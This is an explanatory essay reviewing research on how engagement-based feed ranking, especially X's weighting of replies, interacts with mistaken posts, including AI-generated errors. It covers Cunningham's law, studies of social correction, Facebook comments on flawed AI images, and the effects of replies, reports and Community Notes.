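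The values came from a list of 19 by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which includes caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgments identified the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated amplification, the extra exposure a post gets from the ranker compared with a baseline. Here it meant how much a value raised or lowered the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in For You. They ranked the 19 values by amplification and compared that order with each participant's own ranking, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

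People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. The average correlation between users' values and the values that the feed amplified was −0.150. So the ranker drew on posts that broadly matched users' values but favoured the ones that matched less. The negative correlation is weak, and most of it came from Democrats, as the table shows.

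| Values compared with the participant's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified by the For You feed | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Amplified by the For You feed, replication study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Amplified by the feed, in the participants' opinion | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| In posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| In posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| In posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

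Epstein and colleagues use the last row to explain the difference between the parties. Replies were only 6.8% of participants' interactions, but X's formula at the time weighted them far more heavily than likes. If Democrats tend to reply to posts that clash with their values, the ranker learns to show them more such posts, and they reply again. Epstein and colleagues call this a flywheel. Republicans' replies went to posts slightly in line with their values, so the same process would distort their feeds less.

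In the study, people tended to like and repost posts that matched their values. Only Democrats' replies showed the opposite pattern, and that correlation was close to zero. Stanford HAI's summary, that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, is broader than these results. The researchers had value labels for just 961 interactions, by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the last row of the table is based on about 65 replies.

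Timing is another difficulty, because the extension recorded likes, reposts and replies in the 24 hours after it collected the feeds. Those replies cannot have shaped the feeds that the researchers analysed, and can only stand in for earlier habits. Even with earlier replies, researchers could not tell from an observational study whether people saw unwelcome posts because they replied, or replied because X had shown them unwelcome posts. Nobody changed what the ranker learned from replies and then measured the effect on the feed. Epstein and colleagues say that their explanation still needs a causal test with more data.

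Another possible explanation doesn't involve angry replies. The same paper reports that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies across X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A ranker that favoured whatever was popular platform-wide would then suit Democrats less, even if they never argued with anyone. Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they dispute, but said he did not want to speculate.

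One experiment supports part of this alternative. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative. Because of the random assignment, the ranked feed must have caused these changes. But the researchers switched the whole ranker on or off, so we cannot tell from this result how much replies contributed.

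The Epstein study has limits as evidence about posts with mistakes today. Its measure of amplification leaves out posts by strangers, yet a mistaken post could gain much of its reach among people who don't follow its author. Its feeds also came from the ranker X used in 2024, before the system of January 2026, and X says it has since changed the reply predictor. The ranker most amplified posts expressing rule-following, security and tradition, and put those expressing caring and dependability at a disadvantage. A post about tradition may irritate a reader who cares little for it, but the study did not measure anger.

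### What Twitter users said they wanted

An earlier audit did measure anger, by asking people about the posts in their feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. They rated the emotions each tweet's author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged whether it was hostile to their political out-group, the side they opposed.

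The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked feed, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08.

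Overall, participants wanted the tweets in the ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18. Internal tests at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so for politics at least, the feed kept people there with tweets they said they wanted less.

This fits the idea that engagement is a poor guide to approval, and the chronological baseline largely rules out that people had chosen to follow angry accounts. But the audit can't show that replies were responsible. Twitter's ranker combined ten predictions, including those for reposts and long pauses on a tweet, and any of them could have favoured anger. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and the study captured each feed at a single moment. Milli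 and colleagues point out that a single snapshot could understate the effect, because if users have learned to write what the ranked feed rewards, the chronological feed already contains more anger than it otherwise would.

The researchers also tried building a feed from the ten tweets in the same set that each person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. A feed that follows what people say they want can therefore remove disagreement along with abuse. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without people seeing more from their own side.

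### An experiment with a reward for engagement

Researchers could not change what the ranker rewards in either Twitter study. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, changed it on a small news site of their own. Each participant read about four subjects: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each subject, they saw a ranked list of ten articles about one event, two from each of five political positions between far left and far right. They had to click on one article to read, and could then like it, share it or do both.

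The researchers first showed 432 people lists of articles in random order. Participants preferred articles from their own side and were somewhat more likely to click on articles near the top. Those with the most extreme views said they would like or share about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for moderates and people in the centre.

A second group of 1,534 people saw one of two versions of lists that changed in response to earlier participants. In the neutral version, every click gave an article one point and everybody saw the same ranking. In the other version, a click followed by a like or share gave it 101 points, and left, centre and right participants each saw a ranking based only on their own group's behaviour. Each version ran three times on each subject, with about 250 participants in each run.

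Rewarding engagement and separating the groups raised the extremism of the articles people clicked on in all four subjects, though the increase was not statistically significant for climate change. Left-wing and right-wing participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, and on centrist articles 15–20% less often. People in the centre showed no significant change. Centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 out of 10 in the neutral version, but fell to 5.5 for right-wing participants in the other version, while far-right articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2.

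The experiment shows how a minority can set the order for everyone in its group by performing an action more often than the others do. The most extreme participants gave out more of the 101-point rewards, so the articles they chose moved up, and less extreme readers then clicked on those articles because they were near the top. People who comment on social media are also a small and unusual group, so a high weight on replies could have a similar effect.

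But in this experiment the engagement was a like or a share, and participants mostly chose articles they agreed with. It therefore shows a feedback loop driven by approval, and doesn't show that objecting to content makes it more prominent. The researchers also changed the reward and the personalisation at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. When their simulations varied the two separately, each made consumption more extreme and more polarised, and personalisation had the stronger effect.

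### Arguments that people value

Platforms have reasons unrelated to anger for rewarding replies. Cunningham and colleagues report that workshop participants from several companies had found effortful engagement, such as longer comments, more useful for predicting whether users would come back. In a test of Facebook's 2018 change, which weighted comments heavily, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. This small gain suggests that the change did not simply make people unhappy.

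Some people also want to hear from those they disagree with. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a study of controls that let people choose which values their feed favours, quotes a participant who wanted to see the other side without the feed presenting it "in such a monstrous way". Discussing his own findings, Bernstein told Stanford HAI that feeds should not favour confrontation or serve people only what they agree with.

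A reply predictor can't easily distinguish a good argument from a bad one because both count as replies. Someone who writes a long, patient objection may have enjoyed the exchange and want another, while someone who writes an equally long but furious one may not. But a rule that ignored every critical reply would penalise posts that start useful discussions, including posts with mistakes that readers learn from correcting.

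### When mutes, blocks and "not interested" win

The strongest objection to the loop is that angry people can also respond in ways that lower a post's score. With the August 2026 weights, and if likes stay the same, about 12 extra taps on "not interested", 9 mutes, 16 blocks or 2 reports cancel the effect of 100 extra replies. So the score rises when a post makes people argue without making many of them want it gone, and falls when at least one person hides the post for every nine or so who reply.

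People rarely use the negative controls. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), which used data on YouTube recommendations, found that 60% of users had reported at most one in every thousand videos they saw. The controls are also often hard to find. On TikTok, "Not interested" appears only in the share menu or after a long press on the video. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) found that 44% of the people they surveyed did not know YouTube's version of the button existed.

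A rough calculation suggests that the extra replies to a provocative post sometimes outweigh its extra negative feedback, but not always. If 4% of viewers like an ordinary post, Facebook's ratio implies that two in 10,000 would give negative feedback. A provocative post that drew five times as much would get eight extra negative signals per 10,000 viewers. If these were all taps on "not interested", they would cancel 69 extra replies under X's August weights. Donati and Song's advertisements drew comments from 80 to 130 people per 10,000, so a post that provoked the same number of extra replies would still come out slightly ahead. With the December weight for "not interested" and a reply weight of 5, the negative signals would cancel 89 replies, which is within that range. The calculation combines figures from two platforms with an invented like rate.

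Silent disapproval counts for less than either, and on X it may even help the post. JOPR reports that each second the ranker expects a viewer to spend on a post adds 0.004 to its score. Ten more seconds would add as much as a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the probability of a reply, although the model may rescale the seconds before applying the weight. Someone who reads an infuriating argument to the end and closes the app without responding could therefore cause similar posts to rank higher in their own feed.

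The controls work well when people use them. Liu and colleagues had automated accounts build up an interest in a topic on YouTube and then try to remove it. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average. On TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues compared accounts with the same history of watching cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped the videos and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not interested". The 4.75% was not significantly different from the share for an account with no history.

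Most viewers never give negative feedback, but platforms can also use feedback from those who do to rank posts for everyone else. Facebook trained a model to predict whether a viewer would dismiss a post, for instance by tapping the small X in its corner, and added the prediction to its ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that this cut the prevalence of viral inflammatory content by 8–10%, and that more people described the posts they saw as worth their time. Being able to affect what others see also gives people a reason to abuse the button, and some platforms limit how much one user's reports can count.

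The improvement in a person's feed may not last if they go back to their old behaviour. Kaplan and colleagues had some of the TikTok accounts start watching a topic again after 200 videos of skipping it, and compared them with accounts that kept skipping. The topic returned in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. It returned less often for accounts that had used "Not interested". The experiment tested watching videos, so it is only suggestive about replies, but a cyclist who hides posts about banning bicycles for a month and then answers one may start seeing more of them again.

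## Why mistakes draw replies, and which AI mistakes do

The Facebook users in Mochon and Schwartz's experiment were replying to opinions they opposed. Readers may also want to correct a factual error, such as a post that puts the Grand Canyon in Utah, even if they have no political stake in it. Many internet users assume that such posts draw replies, an idea expressed in Cunningham's Law.

### Cunningham's law

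According to Cunningham's law, the best way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one instead of asking a question. It is named after Ward Cunningham, the programmer who invented the wiki, a website that its readers can edit. The Outline's *I spent a week being wrong online* traces the law to Steven McGeady, a former Intel executive who had worked with Cunningham in the 1980s. McGeady sent it to a New York Times language blog in 2010. Cunningham disowns it, saying in a video that he "never suggested asking questions by posting wrong answers" and that the misquotation "disproves itself by propagating through the internet". If errors reliably drew corrections, the attribution should not have lasted this long.

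Big Think's *Want The Right Answer Online?* gives the usual explanation for the law. Readers of a question can assume somebody else will answer it, but an error gives them a chance to show what they know.

The law compares a wrong answer with a question, but a ranker mostly chooses among statements, some right and some wrong. A correct statement such as "The Grand Canyon is in Arizona" leaves readers with nothing to add. A wrong version could draw more replies, even if a question would draw more than either.

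Internet adages can also fail when tested. Godwin's law holds that the longer an online discussion runs, the more likely someone is to mention the Nazis. Dariusz Jemielniak and his colleagues examined 199 million Reddit posts and found the opposite, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Does Godwin’s law (rule of Nazi analogies) apply in observable reality?* (2021).

Nobody seems to have tested Cunningham's law in that way, or to have published the same post with and without a factual error and then measured its replies or reach. The evidence that mistakes produce replies is therefore indirect. The closest study is a student project by Benge, Jiang and Fogarty (2021), *How Typos Affect Perception of Intelligence*, which ran a randomised experiment with 265 people on spelling errors in social media posts. It found some significant negative effects on how intelligent the author seemed, but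 did not measure whether readers would reply.

In the best-known informal test, described in The Outline, the journalist Kevin Donnellan spent a week posting false, non-political statements on Twitter, Reddit, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube under three invented names. When he put Yellowstone, the Grand Canyon and Yosemite in the wrong states, Facebook travel groups replied with a lot of advice and good-humoured teasing, Reddit users corrected him and Twitter users ignored him. On Reddit he also wrote that Archduke Franz Ferdinand had been stabbed to death and asked what would have happened if he had lived. Some readers pointed out that the assassin used a gun, but others were so interested in the question that they missed the mistake.

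Donnellan then posted a picture of Maat Mons, a volcano on Venus, in an astronomy group with 240,000 members and said it was on Mercury. The post got likes and a compliment, and hours passed before two people objected. On Twitter, nobody answered his claim that two plus two equals five.

He concluded that the law was "a bit of a stretch", because the forums that corrected him would also have answered a straightforward question. His week of posting can't settle the matter, because he posted no accurate versions for comparison. His new Twitter accounts also had no followers, so the tweets may have gone unanswered only because hardly anyone saw them. The astronomy post is better evidence, since its readers knew enough to object and most of them didn't.

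### Who corrects a stranger

Most Americans said they appreciated corrections and considered them a public responsibility, according to earlier research cited in *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword*, a study of news posts in the UK, Germany and Italy. But many of the people interviewed for *How the General Public Navigates Health Misinformation on Social Media*, a Malaysian study, ignored false health claims because they wanted to avoid conflict or thought a correction would be pointless. Some were willing to correct a claim when it affected people they loved or came from someone close to them. Many posts in a ranked feed come from strangers, to whom neither reason applies.

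Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues (2025) measured this reluctance in *Social Correction on Social Media*. They showed 150 Australian undergraduates 20 claims in the form of tweets, half true and half false, chosen from a longer list because other students had said they were likely to comment on them. For each claim, participants judged whether it was true, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, wrote a comment endorsing or disputing it, and then said whether they would really post that comment.

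Participants would have posted 25.7% of their endorsing comments and 21.4% of their disputing ones. Whether they would post depended largely on how confident they were. On average, they were 78% sure of their judgment when they would have posted a disputing comment and 59% sure when they would have kept it to themselves. Even so, about one in five of the disputing comments they would have posted disputed a true claim.

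The counts that Vithanage and colleagues published can also be used to compare the total comments that true and false claims would have drawn, which they did not do.

| Share of viewings that would have led to a posted comment | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Disputing comment | 18.0% | 4.8% |
| Endorsing comment | 7.7% | 16.3% |
| Any comment | 25.7% | 21.1% |

The false claims would have drawn about a fifth more comments than the true ones. The gain is much smaller than one would expect from the number of disputing comments, because false claims also draw fewer comments from people who agree with them. This is weak evidence that falsehood can raise replies. With only ten claims of each kind, the gap could come from their subjects. Participants also reported only what they would do, after the researchers had asked them to think about accuracy and write the comment, which is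 most of the work of commenting on a real platform.

In practice, many false claims seem to draw no reply. Ma, He and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Predicting Social Correction on Twitter*, used a trained classifier to find 1.52 million tweets with false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, posted between December 2020 and July 2021. They then discarded tweets that had no replies and tweets that restricted who could reply, which left 268,990, fewer than 18%. Some of the discarded tweets had restricted replies, but most of the 1.52 million probably drew none.

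Among the tweets that did get replies, about 35% of the replies objected. Ma and colleagues defined objections broadly, including requests for a source and insults to the author as well as replies that pointed out the falsehood, so the figure overstates how many people were correcting the tweet.

Among tweets with similar numbers of replies, the researchers also compared the quarter with the highest share of objections to the quarter with the lowest. The high-objection group had about twice as many angry words, 23% more impolite phrasing and 29% fewer health-related terms. Ma and colleagues suggest that technical vocabulary may put people off replying or make the claim more convincing. Objections were also more common when the author's other tweets used simple language. A language model asked for a health post will usually write something calm, polite and full of technical terms, the style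 that drew the smallest share of objections here.

A ranker could exploit these patterns only if it could predict them. Ma and colleagues trained models on a tweet's wording, its engagement counts and facts about its author. Their best model for whether a tweet would draw any objection scored 0.86 on F1, a measure that combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. Always answering yes would have scored the same, because three quarters of the tweets in the test had drawn an objection. The models did better at telling heavily disputed tweets from lightly disputed ones, scoring 0.80 against 0.68 for always answering yes. How strongly people will object to a false post therefore seems partly predictable, although some of the information the models used, such as the number of likes, exists only after people have seen the post.

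### The notice-and-correct model

Before anyone corrects a mistake, they have to see it, and then they have to bother. A simple model keeps the two steps apart:

P(reply) = b + n × c

Here b is the base rate, the probability that a viewer replies for reasons unrelated to the error, n is the probability that a viewer notices the error, and c is the probability that a viewer who notices it writes a correction. Suppose that two viewers in a thousand would reply anyway, a quarter of viewers notice the error, and 4% of those correct it. The probability of a reply is then 0.002 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.012, six times the base rate. If only one viewer in a hundred notices, the probability is 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0024, only 1.2 times the base rate.

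| Post | Notice (n) | Correct, having noticed (c) | Probability of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | – | – | 0.002 |
| Obvious error | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| Subtle error | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0024 |
| Subtle error, shown to specialists | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.022 |

These numbers are invented, and 0.012 is the figure that put the mistaken post above the accurate one in the earlier scoring example. In the experiment by Vithanage and colleagues, n × c was much higher. The students judged 72% of the false claims to be false and would have publicly disputed a quarter of those, which gives 0.18. But the researchers had told them to look for false claims, and they also judged a third of the true claims to be false, so some of their "noticing" was guesswork.

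Williams (2014), a blogger, reached a similar conclusion in a joking corollary to Cunningham's law. According to the corollary, the mistake must be bad enough to make even the laziest know-it-all join in.

The errors that draw replies are therefore the ones that mislead the fewest people. A map that puts Paris in Spain misleads almost nobody and might draw hundreds of corrections. A post that lists twice the safe dose of a common medicine could mislead many readers and draw no comment, because most of them have no reason to suspect the number. They may also like and share the post.

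Wikipedia offers some support for this, even though its editors repair errors directly instead of replying to them. *Knowledge management by wikis* (2008) described editors of the large Wikipedias undoing obvious vandalism within seconds or minutes, and identified plausible falsehoods as the real problem. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found that having more contributors did not speed up the repair of citations to retracted papers. If the reason for a retraction was striking, editors became more likely to fix the citation as time passed. The number of readers evidently matters less than how easily each of them can see an error.

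The average value of n can hide big differences between viewers. Suppose 2% of viewers are specialists, and half of them spot a subtle error that nobody else does. The average is still 0.01, but a specialist's probability of replying is 0.022, higher than an ordinary viewer's probability of replying to a post with the obvious error. If the ranker could identify the specialists, the post would do well among them.

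*When Being Incorrect Became the Internet's Best Business Model*, an essay by a programmer, describes an example from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The writer confidently told someone there that two conditions in a database query, "at most 999" and "less than 1000", always give the same result. They differ for a value such as 999.1. Few people outside programming would have questioned the claim, but on Stack Overflow it drew many angry comments.

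The model leaves out some things that would reduce the gain. It assumes that everyone who would have replied to an accurate post also replies to the mistaken one, but the students' endorsing comments fell by half when a claim was false. It also doesn't account for the comments already posted. A correction near the top makes the error easy to notice, but it may also make later readers feel there is nothing more to say.

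### Mistakes made on purpose

People who plant mistakes for attention seem to know that the mistakes have to be obvious. Ignite Social Media, a marketing agency, lists deliberate typos, glaring errors and mispronounced names among rage-bait tactics. Content Rebel, a newsletter for creators, recommends odd pronunciations and typos in subtitles or thumbnails. Its main example is a creator who said "bañana" and got about five million views on one video in a week.

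Such advice is good evidence that creators use the tactic, but not that it works. The newsletter doesn't compare the video with one in which the same person says "banana", and creators whose planted mistakes didn't work don't become examples. The newsletter also says the trick works only if the video also teaches, entertains or informs.

Some of the attention comes as shares and quotes rather than replies. A columnist at National Review described a minor public figure whose statement was so absurd that people shared, quoted and mocked it all day. The columnist refused to name the person or repeat the statement, saying that would be free promotion.

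Someone who plants a mistake can make it as visible as they like, but a publisher who posts AI output unread has no such control. Whether a mistake in that output draws replies depends on what kind of mistake the model happened to make.

### Which AI mistakes people notice

People scrolling through a feed seldom look closely enough to notice distortions in AI-generated pictures, even ones as easy to check as the number of fingers on a hand. A cognitive psychologist writing for Stuff (2025) described a feed full of AI-made tiny homes with staircases leading nowhere and sinks inside other sinks. Commenters rarely mentioned these errors and admired the decor. The psychologist guessed that people neither noticed nor cared. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, included in its round-up of AI failures from 2025 an Instagram post by the actor Will Smith with a partly AI-generated crowd,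 in which one man's hand had fused with the hand of the person in front. The post had almost 33,000 likes. Donald Trump Jr. reposted a picture of European leaders waiting outside the US president's office, even though it showed an extra leg between Emmanuel Macron and Ursula von der Leyen.

Misspelled labels on maps and diagrams are easier to notice than misplaced ones. Any literate viewer can spot "Frnace" on a generated map, but seeing that Slovenia and Slovakia are swapped takes some knowledge of geography. Donnellan's misplaced volcano suggests that even an interested audience can take hours to notice such an error. A garbled diagram can also get past people whose job is to check it. Indicator's list includes a paper on diagnosing autism that the journal Scientific Reports published with a nonsensical figure and later retracted.

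An invented fact looks like any other fact on the page. A Super Bowl advertisement for Google's Gemini included the claim that Gouda makes up 50 to 60 percent of the cheese the world eats. A viewer who knows a little about cheese might find that odd, but a wrong figure of 5 percent would have gone unnoticed. The Chicago Sun-Times and other local newspapers published a summer reading list that included several books that don't exist. To catch an invented book, a reader has to know the author's work well or look up the title, which few people do for a post they are about to scroll past. False citations are probably the least visible errors, because most readers never check them. Indicator reports that 404 Media found at least 18 cases of lawyers apologising for AI errors in court filings, where opponents and judges have a professional reason to check.

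An implausible story has no single detail to correct, so some readers doubt all of it, as moderators did with the Reddit post about the affair, while others take it seriously and offer advice. Readers' sympathies also affect whether they doubt a story. The podcaster Joe Rogan believed a fake video of Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, dancing down an escalator in an obscene anti-Trump shirt. When his producer corrected him, Rogan said he had believed it because he thought Walz was capable of it. People who dislike the person in a fake video are less likely to notice that it is fake, so corrections will tend to come from the person's supporters, and a ranker will tend to treat them like any other political argument.

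By this reasoning, visibly broken pictures and garbled lettering should get the most corrections of any AI mistakes, and invented citations the fewest. The best available test of the prediction about pictures is a study of Facebook comments.

### Comments on 146 AI-generated Facebook images

In *The illusion of reality*, Márk Miskolczi, a researcher at Corvinus University of Budapest, studied how people respond to AI-generated images on ordinary public Facebook pages. Miskolczi refreshed a Facebook feed until a suspicious picture appeared, of a doctor whose birthday everyone had supposedly forgotten. A search for similar posts led to 12 public pages, many of them religious, with names such as "Love of God" and "Old House". Miskolczi chose them to cover a range of themes, so they are not a representative sample of Facebook.

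The study included 146 images. Each had faults from at least two of eight categories, and an online detector rated each at least 60% likely to be AI-generated. The categories included wrong numbers of fingers or teeth, mismatched eyes, floating objects, shadows that don't fit the light, unreadable lettering and deformed figures in crowds. Others, such as overly smooth skin or an overly symmetrical face, are hints of AI generation more than mistakes.

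Miskolczi collected 11,547 public comments on these posts. Bots write some comments under posts like these, so he checked each one for ten warning signs, including identical phrases on unrelated posts and profiles with hardly any friends. He removed comments with two or more signs, which left 9,082, and then dropped 160 that were meaningless or incomplete. He sorted the remaining 8,922 into themes, using keyword searches to count most of them.

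Most commenters responded to the picture as if it were real. Birthday wishes made up 22% of the comments, encouragement 20%, religious messages 17%, and thanks or congratulations 12%. Only 520 comments, or 5.8% of the total, were sceptical or critical, although the paper gives the share as 5.28%.

| Sceptical or critical comments | Number | Share of all 8,922 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned AI or said the picture was fake | 269 | 3.0% |
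| Scolded other commenters for believing it | 151 | 1.7% |
| Doubted how the object was made, but not that a person made it | 84 | 0.9% |
| Made an ironic joke about the picture | 16 | 0.2% |

The 84 people who doubted the technique thought somebody had really made the cake or the tablecloth, and told the maker that this was not the way to do it. Excluding them, 436 commenters, or 4.9%, showed that they had recognised a fake.

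Miskolczi selected all of these images for their visible faults. If the faults had multiplied replies as in the invented example, corrections would have outnumbered ordinary comments five to one. Instead, sceptical comments of every kind added about 6% to the rest. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a flawed AI picture gets its replies from people who spot the flaw.

The 4.9% covers only people who chose to comment, so it doesn't show how many viewers noticed. Somebody who sees a sixth finger may just scroll on. A page's owner can also hide unwelcome comments, as Donati and Song did in their experiment, so the criticism that remains may be less than people wrote. An ironic "Happy birthday!" also looks the same as a sincere one, and PsyPost points out that the study can't establish how many people sincerely believed the images and how many were being ironic.

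The theme of a picture helps explain why people missed its faults. In the research, viewers tended to be more sceptical of pictures about ethnic conflict than of pictures of old couples and village life. Miskolczi thinks existing comments mattered too. In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI-generated images on Facebook*, he called comment sections "credibility engines", because once friendly replies pile up, newcomers take the picture for real. If he is right, early comments can make later viewers less likely to notice a mistake. He was also surprised at how often a poor image did well as long as its story was moving.

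### Correction, complaint and sincere belief

A flawed AI post can draw replies from people who want to correct a mistake, people who object to AI content and people who believe what they see. A ranking system counts all their replies, but only the first group is responding to the error.

If the publisher had checked the post and fixed its mistakes, the corrections would disappear. Most of the complaints would remain, since a person who writes "STOP AI" under a picture of a farmer would probably still object if the farmer had the right number of fingers. Replies from people who believe the post would also remain, and might increase. So only the corrections give a publisher a reason to leave mistakes in.

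In Miskolczi's data, very few comments objected to anything specific in the picture. The closest were the 84 about technique and some of the 16 jokes, such as one asking whether potatoes come out of the ground already washed. Together these made up about 1% of the comments. The other 420 sceptical comments complained that the picture was fake or that people believed it. An image generator that drew perfect hands would not have prevented many of those.

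The believers wrote most of the replies, as they seem to have done before. In *AI-generated spam is starting to fill social media. Here's why*, NPR's Bond (2024) described pictures of smiling amputees and of disabled mothers in the mud, which drew thousands of comments from people who appeared to think the pictures were real. Bond also spoke to a member of a group that shares and debunks such images. Members of such groups reply far more readily than ordinary viewers, but there are few of them.

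Corrections can make up a much larger share of replies when people know the facts and have a reason to want them right. *SEAM* (2026) tested an AI system that stored what members of a small community told it and posted connections between their memories. The members left 155 unprompted follow-ups on 71 of its posts. About a quarter corrected the system's memory or added to the post. The system had recorded somebody's pet rat as a cat, confused one park with another and mistaken a musical keyboard for a computer keyboard. If we also count challenges to its completeness and questions about how it knew things, about two in five follow-ups disputed or repaired what it had posted.

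The members were correcting claims about their own lives, among people they knew, in a system that would keep using the information. Most viewers have none of these reasons to correct a stranger's post that names the wrong moon of Saturn. But in a neighbourhood group, a fan forum or the comments under a post about a viewer's home town, many people know and care about the subject, so an unchecked AI post there could draw corrections at a rate similar to SEAM's.

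### Errors that have become rarer

Miskolczi's checklist, which he applied to images from the spring of 2025, is already partly out of date. By late 2026, the leading image generators usually draw the right number of fingers and can spell the words on a sign. Language models stopped making most spelling and grammar mistakes some years earlier. People can see these kinds of mistakes without knowing anything about the subject.

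AI-generated images still contain visible errors, such as the fused hands and extra legs in Indicator's examples from the second half of 2025. A publisher who wants hundreds of pictures a day has little reason to pay for the best model. Crowded scenes and diagrams with many labels also give a generator more chances to make errors than a portrait does.

Invented facts have also become rarer, but they are still common enough to matter: Claude Sonnet 5 had an error rate of about a quarter without web search. Models that can look things up make fewer of these mistakes, but someone producing posts in bulk may not use one.

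If the remaining mistakes are harder to see, each draws fewer replies. In the model, when the share of viewers who notice an error falls from 25% to 1%, the extra probability of a reply falls by 96%, from 0.01 to 0.0004. Accidental errors in AI posts should therefore draw less attention in 2026 than in 2024, and a reader who trusts such a post is less likely to find a warning in the comments. Publishers who want corrections can still plant mistakes, and asking a model for a picture with a misspelt sign takes no more effort than asking for a correct one.

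## What a correction does to the post it corrects

Suppose an AI-written post on X lists medicines and gives twice the safe dose for one of them, and a pharmacist notices. Replying with a correction may inform readers who open the thread, but it also adds engagement to the post. The pharmacist could instead quote the post, share a screenshot of it, report it or propose a Community Note, a correction that X shows under a post once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Each option gives the ranking system a different signal and reaches different readers.

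| Form of correction | Signal to X's ranker (August 2026 weights) | Who sees the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | This viewer replies to such posts (5) | People who open the thread, and some of the corrector's followers |
| Quote post | This viewer quotes such posts (5) | The corrector's audience, with the original embedded |
| Screenshot | Little beyond the time the corrector spent on the original | The corrector's audience |
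| Community Note | No direct signal, but readers react differently afterwards | Everyone who sees the post once the note is public |
| Report | This viewer reports such posts (−234) | Nobody outside the platform |

### Replies, quotes, screenshots and reports

The pharmacist's reply helps the list spread mainly by raising the predicted chance that similar people will reply. X can also recommend the reply itself to the pharmacist's followers. JOPR found that X multiplies the score of a reply from a followed account by 0.75, the same reduction that strangers' posts get, and drops the reply if the post it answers fails to load. If several posts from one thread qualify for a feed, X keeps only the one with the highest score. A follower who sees the list through the pharmacist's reply therefore sees the correction too, while someone who is shown the list directly has to open the thread to find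 it.

A quote post puts the correction above the original. The pharmacist's followers can't easily miss it, but people who have already read the list probably won't see it. Some followers will also click through to the original and react there. With a screenshot, all the likes and replies go to the pharmacist's own post, but readers can't easily check the original or its context.

A report gives readers no information. JOPR notes that reports could still affect a post outside the scoring formula, through moderation or the training of X's models. Reporting may work when a post gives a dangerous dose, but moderators have little reason to act on a wrong date.

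Many X users now tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, in a reply to ask it to correct a post. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 requests to Grok from March to May 2025. About 80% were replies in existing threads, and 17.8% asked Grok to verify something. Grok answered quickly, but its answers rarely reached anyone except the person who asked.

A ranker counts "is this true?" like any other reply, even when the post is accurate. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 29,294 posts that users had questioned in this way in January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Grok's verdicts are rough. In an earlier test on 188 posts, it agreed with a professional fact-checker only 57.9% of the time, though the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. Even so, a sizeable share of replies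 expressing doubt probably go to accurate posts.

### What happens after a Community Note appears

Posts that receive notes were usually already spreading unusually well, so researchers learn little about the notes' effect by comparing these posts with others. They have to estimate how each post would have spread without its note. According to *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024), X did not itself reduce the visibility of posts with notes, so any fall after a note came from users' reactions.

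The best-known estimate of a note's effect comes from Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, published in PNAS. They tracked about 40,000 posts for which contributors had proposed notes. For each post whose note became public, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of posts without public notes that had spread in the same way up to that moment. They estimated the note's effect from the gap that followed between the post and its synthetic control. Chains of reposts from one person to the next became shorter, though not narrower.

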